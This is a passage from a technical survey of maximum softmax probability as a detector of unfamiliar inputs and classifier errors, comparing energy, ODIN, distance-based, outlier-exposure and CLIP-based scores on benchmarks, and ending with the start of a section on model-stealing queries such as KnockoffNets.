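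Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove a general version of this. When one class is missing from training, the best rule rejects an input if its MSP is *above* a certain cutoff. The other classes' probabilities are divided by their sum, which is smaller when the missing class is more likely, so dividing by it inflates them more. The cutoff differs between inputs and depends on probabilities the classifier doesn't have, so reversing the detector would not help. They also show that, for some sets of class probabilities, no MSP threshold reproduces the best rule.

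### Two bell curves

A one-dimensional example separates confidence from familiarity completely. Two classes are equally common, and each input is a single number. The left-hand class follows a normal distribution with variance 1 centred at −2, and the right-hand class one centred at +2. The two densities are proportional to exp(−(x + 2)²/2) and exp(−(x − 2)²/2). Dividing the right-hand density by the left-hand one leaves exp(4x), so the true probability of the right-hand class is

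1 / (1 + exp(−4x)).

For the last column of the table, suppose that outside inputs follow a much wider normal distribution, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10.

| x | Probability of the likelier class | Density of familiar inputs | Outside density ÷ familiar density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | about 9 × 10⁻⁷² | about 6 × 10⁶⁸ |

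An input of 20 would almost never occur in the familiar data, yet it has the highest MSP in the table. An input of 0 is fairly ordinary, with about a quarter of the density at x = 2, and has the lowest MSP possible with two classes. The high MSP at 20 is correct if the input belongs to one of the two classes. It would then almost certainly belong to the right-hand one, because it lies 18 standard deviations from that centre and 22 from the other. But the MSP doesn't measure whether the input belongs to either class.

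The same score detects errors well. The classifier is wrong on 2.3% of familiar inputs, those that fall on the wrong side of 0 for their class. A threshold of 0.95 flags inputs between roughly −0.74 and 0.74, which covers about 10% of familiar inputs and 86% of the errors, but it never flags unfamiliar inputs such as 20 or 2,000.

### The theorem on ReLU networks

Confidence can also rise with distance in models that don't use bell curves. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for most of the image classifiers then in use. These networks apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, between layers of multiplication and addition. Each network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each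 region, the logits follow a fixed linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class.

The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x, the MSP of αx, the same input multiplied by a number α, approaches 1 as α grows. The proof has two steps:

1. As α grows, αx moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them for good.
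2. In that last region, each logit grows or shrinks in proportion to α, apart from a constant. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, which happens only for a negligible set of inputs, the gaps between the largest logit and the others grow without limit. The MSP is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), so it tends to 1.

The condition on V is weak, because identical rows would mean that the gap between two classes' logits stays exactly constant throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data, since the gaps still grow without limit. The result depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, so every class gets nearly the same probability far from the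 data.

The theorem's most important condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested its construction anyway by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the MSP reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for their MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they forced the amplified images back into the valid pixel range, about 99% or more still had an MSP above 95%. A network can therefore be highly confident on meaningless images within the valid range, although most images that reach a classifier are nothing like amplified noise.

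Changing the network can remove the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score is designed to outgrow the others far from the training data, and proves that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high there. A developer who has only the outputs of a trained classifier can't make that change.

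### Why the MSP often works anyway

These arguments make the good results of 2016 look surprising. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) tries to explain them. It reports that scores based on softmax confidence reach AUROCs of 75% to 99% across data sets and networks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

Their explanation concerns the last step of the network. The last hidden layer summarises the input as a list of numbers, z, and each class has its own weight vector, w. Apart from a small constant, the logit for a class is

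‖w‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ,

where ‖ ‖ denotes length and θ is the angle between w and z. Training makes z long for familiar inputs and points it along the weight vector of the right class. The earlier layers act as a filter that keeps whatever helps to separate the training classes and discards the rest. An unfamiliar input usually contains fewer of these features, which makes z shorter, or contains them in odd combinations, which turns z away from every weight vector. Both changes tend to shrink the gaps between logits.

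The arrangement of the classes matters too. In trained networks the weight vectors have similar lengths and spread out almost evenly, which leaves large regions of low confidence between them. If we assume a perfectly even arrangement of K classes with weight vectors of length 1, and an equal angle between z and every class but the top one, the MSP becomes

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

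with θ now the angle to the top class. For ten classes, a familiar input with ‖z‖ = 10 and cos θ = 0.9 has an MSP of 0.9996. An unfamiliar one with ‖z‖ = 5 and cos θ = 0.5 has an MSP of 0.70.

Pearce and colleagues tested both parts of the explanation. They fixed the weight vectors of a small network in various arrangements, trained the rest of the network on three kinds of digit, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but only the even arrangement and the one learned in training gave a high AUROC. To test the filter, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white 9 × 9-pixel patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable features of digits.

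This also explains why the bell curves are a poor guide to image classifiers. The input in that example is a single number. It has no features to filter, and the easiest way to make it unusual is to make it large, which raises confidence. An unfamiliar photograph has the same range of pixel values as a familiar one but different content.

The filter can also cause failures by mapping a familiar and an unfamiliar input to nearly the same z. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this matters for networks trained from scratch on each of five small-image data sets, with the other four as OOD. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and replacing it with an estimate of the density of z raised this to 92.6%. They therefore attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall from 100% to high confidence far from the data and to overlap among the training classes, and the remaining 7.4 points to overlap between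 familiar and unfamiliar inputs in z. If their density estimate was imperfect, some of the 7.4 points have other causes. Pretrained networks had almost no shortfall, but those tests used satellite images, pets, flowers, bean leaves and medical images, which are easy to tell apart.

Late in training, the examples of each class shrink towards a single point, a process known as neural collapse. Pearce and colleagues include small clusters in their ideal arrangement, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing the clusters to be tighter made OOD detection worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation for networks trained on a single kind of image, such as one type of medical scan. Training compresses their features into the few directions that separate the classes, so scores based on logits or distances become less sensitive to changes in other directions. *Breaking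 Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also attributes missed OOD inputs to this compression, even though it helps classification. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network trained in different ways and found that average OOD detection first rose with accuracy and then fell.

### Familiar inputs with low scores

A classifier with many dog breeds among its classes may give three of them a probability of 1/3 each for a photograph of a dog that is just like those in its training set. The MSP is then 0.33, although the dog classes together have a probability of 1. Merging the three breeds into one class would raise the MSP to 1 for the same photograph. Rejecting the photograph, as Chow's rule does, is right if the breed matters, since any answer has a two-thirds chance of being wrong. But flagging it as out-of-distribution because of its low MSP would be a false alarm.

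Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from several classes but have only one official label. They used human annotations to pick out the images with more than one correct label. Uncertainty was much higher on these than on other ImageNet images, and scores based on logits separated them from images of outside classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

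One remedy is to score the two reasons for rejection separately. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) extends Chow's rule with an explicit OOD class. The system rejects an input as OOD if that class has the highest probability, and as ambiguous if a known class has the highest probability but that probability is below a threshold. The photograph of the dog would then count as ambiguous, provided that the classifier can estimate the probability of the OOD class.

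### Inputs made to score high

An attacker can also choose inputs to deceive the detector. If they can measure how the MSP changes with the input, they can alter a meaningless image step by step until its MSP is high. Chow's rule doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee covers only inputs from the familiar source, and these images come from a search for high scores.

A detector can do almost perfectly on random noise and still fail on noise altered to raise the MSP. Hein and colleagues started with noise images and searched for such alterations, limiting how much each pixel could change. The altered images still looked nothing like the training data. On the MNIST network, the original noise had an average MSP of 46%, and the detector's AUROC was 99.8%. After the search, the average MSP was 100% and the AUROC was 3%, far worse than guessing, because nearly every noise image now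 scored higher than nearly every digit. On the other three data sets, the AUROC after the search was between 0% and 4%.

Training can make high-confidence noise harder to find. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to give near-uniform probabilities on the highest-confidence noise they could find near each noise image, the AUROC on optimised noise rose to between 99% and 100%, with little change in ordinary test error. The method did not improve detection of all unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 85.6% with ordinary training and 85.2% with the new method.

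### Do such methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures share a cause that a better score cannot remove. A classifier learns what separates its own classes from each other, but nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates them from everything else. Researchers therefore treat the MSP as a measure of uncertainty about whether any label is correct, when it measures uncertainty about which label is correct.

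A small demonstration used a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's internal features for cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 54%. The logits are computed from the same features, so no score based on the logits can recover information missing from those features.

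To estimate the loss in large models, they trained a linear detector on the features of both familiar and OOD images, though an ordinary detector never sees OOD images in training. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. For ImageNet against a set of images from other classes, this error was still over 5 points for the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data. The error may not be strictly irreducible, since a nonlinear detector might do better with the same features, but ordinary detectors did worse than the linear one. Across 14 ImageNet models, the MSP and similar scores accepted on average more than 60% of OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer test with OOD images found inside ImageNet's own validation set, every ordinary classifier accepted most of the OOD images at the same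 threshold, even with the best of 21 detectors.

The evidence from language is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so many researchers would want the model to accept its examples.

Li and colleagues also argue that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem. With unlimited familiar data, nothing would remain to learn about the classifier's parameters and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Adding an "anything else" class works only if the outliers used in training resemble those the classifier meets later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the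 extra class but did not do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The disagreement with Pearce and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Both papers identify overlapping features as a major cause of failure. Pearce and colleagues call the MSP a partial measure of epistemic uncertainty, and they warn that their results cover unrelated data sets with little ambiguity. Whether a partial measure is good enough depends on the OOD inputs. Any detector that reads only the outputs needs OOD inputs to produce different outputs from familiar ones, and the MSP also needs their confidence to be lower, but ordinary training guarantees neither. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) derives conditions that the possible distributions must satisfy before any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs, and proves that detection is impossible to learn in settings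 where those conditions fail.

One reply is that some apparent failures come from badly built tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 33% on scanned documents to an "OOD" class that had been in the training data. Retraining without that class raised the AUROC to 91%. The detector was not the MSP, but the same mistake could affect any method. The study still supports Li and colleagues' main point. In 19 settings without this flaw, a linear detector trained with OOD labels had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such labels closed the gap.

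Another reply is to accept the critique and change the task. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions, whatever their source. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* takes a similar position, as its title indicates. The new task is closer to the one for which Chow's rule justifies the MSP. A drawing of a dog that the classifier labels correctly no longer counts as a missed detection. This reply doesn't help an owner who needs to know where an input came from.

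## Alternative scores and how the baseline compares with them now

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the MSP. Most leave the classifier unchanged and compute a different score from its logits or internal features, while a few change its training. Each addresses a particular weakness of the MSP, but often does worse in another respect.

### The size of the logits

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so the MSP discards their overall size. Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives one photograph logits of (10, 5, 5) and another (3, −2, −2). The gaps are the same, so both photographs have an MSP of 0.987. But trained networks tend to give familiar inputs larger logits, so the second photograph is more suspect.

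Two scores keep this information. The maximum logit is simply the largest logit, with no softmax. The energy score is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)),

and a detector flags inputs whose energy is high.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 10 | −10.0 |
| 3, −2, −2 | 0.987 | 3 | −3.0 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.333 | 10 | −11.1 |

The last row resembles the photograph of a dog that could be any of three breeds. Its MSP is as low as possible, but its maximum logit equals that of the first row, and its energy is the lowest of all. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive the identity behind this:

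log MSP = maximum logit + E.

If two inputs have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower MSP also has the lower energy. High logits for several classes make an input look more out-of-distribution under the MSP but more in-distribution under the energy score.

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019, final version 2022), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed using the maximum logit as the score for classifiers with many similar classes. These classifiers often split their probability between several labels for a familiar image. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 90.1% with the MSP and only 90.2% with the maximum logit. On a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, switching to the maximum logit raised the average from 76% to 86%. Most of that gain came from images very unlike the training data. The AUROC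 rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of other kinds of scene.

The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels, whose probabilities don't have to sum to one. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it reached an AUROC of 90%. Applying a softmax to the same logits and using the MSP lowered the AUROC by almost 20 points.

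Liu and colleagues illustrate the energy score with a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. Their MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, and their energies were −11.2 and −7.1. Both scores rank the two images correctly, and the wider gap between the energies doesn't itself improve detection, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. In the full test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with in-distribution as the positive class, energy was much better than MSP at the threshold that gives 95% TPR, lowering the average FPR from 51% to 33%. Overall, the two scores performed about equally well. Energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it lowered the AUROC on textures and house numbers.

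Liu and colleagues also argue that energy, unlike the MSP, is aligned with the probability density of the input. Familiar inputs do tend to get larger logits, and so lower energy, but ordinary training does not enforce this alignment. The usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, and adding 10 to every logit for an image lowers its energy by 10 without changing those probabilities.

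### Temperature and ODIN

Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax also changes the MSP. Developers usually do this to improve calibration, and choose T on held-out familiar data. The scaling doesn't change the predicted class, but it may change how inputs rank by MSP.

Temperature scaling can change how the MSP ranks inputs when there are three or more classes, although it is often said not to, including in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). With two classes the ranking stays the same, because the MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), which rises with the gap between the two logits at every temperature T.

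| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.427 |
| 6, 3, −9 | 0.953 | 0.509 |

At T = 1 the first input scores higher, because its top logit leads the runner-up by 4 and the second input's leads by only 3. At T = 10 the order reverses. When T is large, the MSP for n classes is approximately

(1/n) × (1 + (maximum logit − mean logit) / T),

so the mean of all the logits matters more than the runner-up. The maximum exceeds the mean by 2.7 for the first input and by 6 for the second, whose very low third logit pulls its mean down.

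ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues mentioned earlier, combines a high temperature with a small change to the input:

1. Compute the MSP of the image x at a high temperature.
2. Find the direction in which changing each pixel would raise that MSP.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log MSP(x; T)).
4. Run the classifier on x′, and use its MSP at the same temperature as the score.

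The method relies on two regularities that *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) describes. When the logits are scaled by a large constant, the largest one stands out from the rest more for familiar inputs than for OOD ones, and the change in step 3 raises the MSP more for familiar inputs than for OOD ones. As *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) points out, the usual search for good values of T and ε assumes access to some OOD data, which the plain MSP doesn't need.

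Easy test data may have inflated ODIN's early results. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier researchers had tuned ODIN and other methods on the test images. For their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, they used separate images for tuning. They also excluded two image collections used in the original ODIN experiments, because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. Under these conditions, ODIN did worse than the MSP on every near-OOD test. On CIFAR-10, for example, ODIN scored 82.9% and the MSP scored 88.0%.

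### Distances between features

All of these scores are computed from the logits, so none can use information that the output layer has discarded. Distance methods instead use the features in the last hidden layer to measure how far an input lies from the training data.

The Mahalanobis detector fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class. If h is the feature vector of an input, μₖ the average for class k and Σ the covariance matrix that the classes share, the score is

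M(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ).

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. A variant, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training data, so that a feature vector counts as suspicious only if it fits the classes worse than it fits the data as a whole. The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the training features and uses the distance from the input's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among them.

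Distance-based scores address the problem in the earlier example with two bell curves, but they still fail when familiar and unfamiliar features overlap. They also need access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that storing many feature vectors takes memory and can expose the training data to privacy attacks, and that some methods, including KNN, can take orders of magnitude longer to run than the MSP.

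Other detectors alter the features before computing a score. ReAct clips unusually large activations, ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest, and SCALE rescales activations without removing any. All three usually then compute the energy score.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the MSP and changed the training instead. Outlier exposure shows the classifier a large collection of outside inputs and trains it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each of them. The loss has two parts:

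L = average over familiar (x, y) of −log p_y(x) + λ × average over outliers x′ of H(x′),

where H(x′) = −(1/n) × (log p₁(x′) + … + log pₙ(x′)).

The familiar part rewards a high probability for the correct label y. H measures how far the probabilities for an outlier are from uniform, and λ sets its weight. With three classes, H is lowest, at 1.10, when each has a probability of one third. It rises to 3.08 for probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so a confident prediction on an outlier incurs a large penalty. After training, the developer can use the MSP as before.

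Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to give low confidence to out-of-distribution inputs, and changing the score cannot correct this. Outlier exposure does so by including outliers in training. In the original experiments, the benefit extended to kinds of outlier absent from training, but its size depends on which outliers are used. When Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-100 classifier, it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. They attribute the large near-OOD gain to the training outliers, which closely resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Accuracy on in-distribution images fell slightly, from 77.3% to 76.8%.

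Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a classifier to give outliers high energy and familiar images low energy. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR at 95% TPR to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. Both results depend on a large and varied set of outliers, 80 million small images from the web.

### Near and far inputs on large benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 tests about 40 methods under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD and then far-OOD images, and the network each classifier used. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

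| Score | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet-200 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| MSP with temperature | 88.1 / 91.0 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
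| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

For ImageNet, the MSP is clearly behind on far-OOD images, where it ranks about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 4% for ASH. On near-OOD images, ASH leads by only two points. For CIFAR-10, ASH is 13 points behind the MSP on near-OOD images. KNN does well there, but it is five points behind the MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no single winner.

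Only the MSP with temperature beats the plain MSP in all six comparisons, by between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Temperature therefore changes the ranking, since the AUROC would otherwise have stayed the same. Methods with tunable settings had some advantage, because Zhang and colleagues chose those settings on a separate set of OOD images.

These figures come from tests that did not include changes in the appearance of familiar objects. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled ImageNet images to the normal inputs, the MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD ones. Most competing methods also lost more than ten points on near-OOD images, so flagging blurred dogs along with unknown animals is a problem across the field.

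Changing the network can also change the ranking of the scores. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, while relative Mahalanobis did much better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found a similar effect when only the training recipe changed. Across its 56 versions of the ResNet-50, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, and the MSP ranked among the lower methods. But ASH, SCALE and ReAct did best or nearly best on the version with standard training, which researchers usually use to develop new scores. The interaction between score and training recipe accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also ranks SCALE first and ASH second among general methods for far-OOD images on ImageNet,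 but it too used ResNets.

### Classifiers built from class names

Softmax is more useful in models that match images with text. CLIP, the best known of these, uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a phrase into a vector. To build a classifier without any training images, a developer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and measures the cosine similarity between each phrase's vector and the image's vector. The prediction is the class with the highest similarity.

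*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) applies a softmax to these similarities and takes the largest probability. It calls the result maximum concept matching, or MCM. If sₖ is the similarity to class k and τ is the temperature,

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)).

This is the MSP with similarities as logits. The softmax helps because an unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to all the class names, while a familiar one is clearly more similar to one of them than to the rest. Suppose a familiar image has similarities of (0.28, 0.20, 0.20) and an unfamiliar one has (0.28, 0.27, 0.27). The largest similarity is the same for both, but with τ = 0.01 their MCM scores are 0.999 and 0.58.

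Here the MSP keeps useful information that the maximum logit discards. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that MCM generally separates familiar from OOD inputs better than the maximum logit does, the reverse of the finding for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A likely reason is that cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so it ignores the length of the image's vector, which contributes to the size of ordinary logits.

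The temperature matters a great deal because the similarities are so close together. With τ = 1, the two scores in the example would be 0.35 and 0.34, and with a thousand classes, the many irrelevant names would add more to the softmax denominator than the few close competitors. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise uses MCM as its baseline and notes that the MSP without a suitable temperature is a poor choice for such models.

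CLIP was trained on a vast range of images, but it is a good detector only in some settings. In OpenOOD, it was much better on far-OOD images than an ImageNet classifier with the same kind of network, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, found the same pattern, and worse results outside CLIP's usual domain. On close-up pictures of textures, CLIP was very poor at detecting near-OOD images, and a ResNet-18 trained on textures did much better. COOkeD averages the class probabilities of three models (CLIP, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and an ordinary classifier) and computes the MSP or the entropy of the average. This outperformed earlier CLIP-based and classifier-based methods, and worked better with corrupted images and wrong training labels.

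When a model takes class names as input, a developer can also add the missing "none of these" option. NegLabel does this by adding dictionary words that are very unlike the real class names. An unfamiliar image may match some of these words, which leaves less probability for the real classes.

### Testing errors and outside inputs together

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD count a flagged familiar photograph as a false alarm, even if the classifier has mislabelled it. This penalises the MSP for flagging likely errors, which is the use that Chow's rule justifies. *One Model, Many Behaviors* separated the detection of unfamiliar images from the detection of misclassified ones for three scores. GRAM uses statistics of activations from many layers of the network.

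| AUROC for separating | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified familiar images from OOD images | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| Misclassified familiar images from OOD images | 68% | 84% | 90% |
| Correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones | 85% | 63% | 50% |

The MSP was the best of the three at separating correct predictions from OOD images. It did worse at separating all in-distribution images from OOD images only because it also gave low scores to in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong. GRAM's scores did not depend on whether the classifier was right, which helped it identify OOD images but made it useless for finding the classifier's errors.

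Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that many papers test the wrong thing. Researchers often justify OOD detection as a way to stop classifiers from failing silently, but measure how well a detector identifies a change of data set. Jaeger and colleagues instead tested whether detectors caught wrong predictions, including ordinary mistakes and errors caused by corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and new classes.

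The comparison uses AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. AURC averages the error rate among accepted inputs as the accepted share grows from a small group of the highest-scoring inputs to all of them. A low value can come from a better score or a better classifier. The results below are average error rates for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test inputs | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
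|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |

The alternative scores beat the MSP only on new classes, by between 1 and 2 points. The test for new classes leaves out familiar images that the classifier got wrong. On unseen varieties, the maximum logit lost slightly more than it had gained on new classes, and the Mahalanobis score lost almost 9 points. The pattern was similar across six data sets. The MSP, or a version averaged over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, was the best score or close to it everywhere except on new classes.

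In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, so inputs with gaps of 20 and 40 get the same score. Confident networks produce many such ties. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer, the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic, 85.9% in 32-bit and 69.3% in 16-bit. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or a higher softmax temperature, and warn that other papers may have underrated the MSP on vision transformers because of this rounding.

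Later work mostly agrees that the MSP detects errors well compared with other scores. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) found that the MSP had the best AUROCs for detecting misclassified images on both networks it tested, although its own method was better at avoiding high scores for wrong predictions. In a test with ten classes, *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that feature distance ranked errors less well than confidence did, and that adding it to the MSP and entropy made error detection worse. *VOLTA* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes a general trade-off in which many methods that beat the MSP on OOD inputs lose some ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. No alternative score in these studies does best on every task. The scores with the largest gains on far-OOD images gain little on near-OOD ones, and those also tested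 on error detection usually do worse at it than the MSP.

One response is to use two scores. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) proposes SIRC, which uses a softmax score to find errors and adds information about the features to find OOD inputs. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li, Sha and colleagues set a threshold for each score and accept a prediction only if both scores pass. They measure success with F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. The CIFAR-100 classifier is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet classifier is DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

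| Familiar and outside inputs | MSP alone | Best other score alone | MSP with the best second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 67.42 | 67.42 | 67.67 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 57.03 | 58.03 | 59.16 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 70.55 | 70.54 | 70.70 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 79.05 | 79.37 | 79.60 |

No other score beat the MSP on near-OOD inputs, and adding a second score hardly helped. A second score helped more on far-OOD inputs, especially when the benefit was averaged over many thresholds. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis score lowered the AURC (which here counts every accepted OOD input as an error) from 9.8% to 7.7%. The best second score differed between data sets, and SIRC improved on the MSP's AURC for CIFAR-100 but not for ImageNet.

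The F1 comparison also favours two scores because it uses the thresholds that work best on the test data. A second score can't lower the best F1, since its threshold can always be set so low that it changes nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues ran a fairer test by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the outside data and applying them to handwritten digits. F1 was then 24.4 for the MSP alone, 24.9 for ReAct alone, and 26.0 for the two together. The pair would have reached 31.9 with the best thresholds for the digits. This 5.9-point loss from not knowing what the outside inputs would look like is far larger than the pair's gain over either score alone.

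## How the score became a detector of suspicious queries

A few years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP for other purposes, researchers on model stealing noticed that a thief's queries tend to be unfamiliar to the model. Anyone with enough labelled data from the right source could train their own classifier and would have little reason to steal one. Researchers therefore usually assume a data-limited attacker, who has few or none of the original training examples and must query the model with other data.

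### Where an attacker gets queries

The simplest substitute is real data from another source. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried this with an attacker who doesn't know the model's design, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attack, which later papers call KnockoffNets, has two steps:

1. Send the model a large collection of images and record the probabilities it returns for each.
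2. Train a clone model to return the same probabilities for the same images.

If the target model assigns class k probability pₖ and the clone assigns it qₖ, the training loss for an image is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The surrogate images sent as queries need not belong to any of the target's classes. A dog-breed classifier will always mislabel a photograph of a cat, but its probabilities still depend on features such as the fur and the shape of the ears, and the clone learns to respond to those features in the same way.

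Orekondy and colleagues copied four image classifiers, using images from general collections such as ImageNet as queries. ImageNet included 42% of the classes in a classifier of 256 kinds of object, 1% of those in a classifier of 200 bird species, and none of those in one that graded diabetic eye disease. They report that random images from a different source can produce a copy that performs well, and they made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image service for as little as $30.

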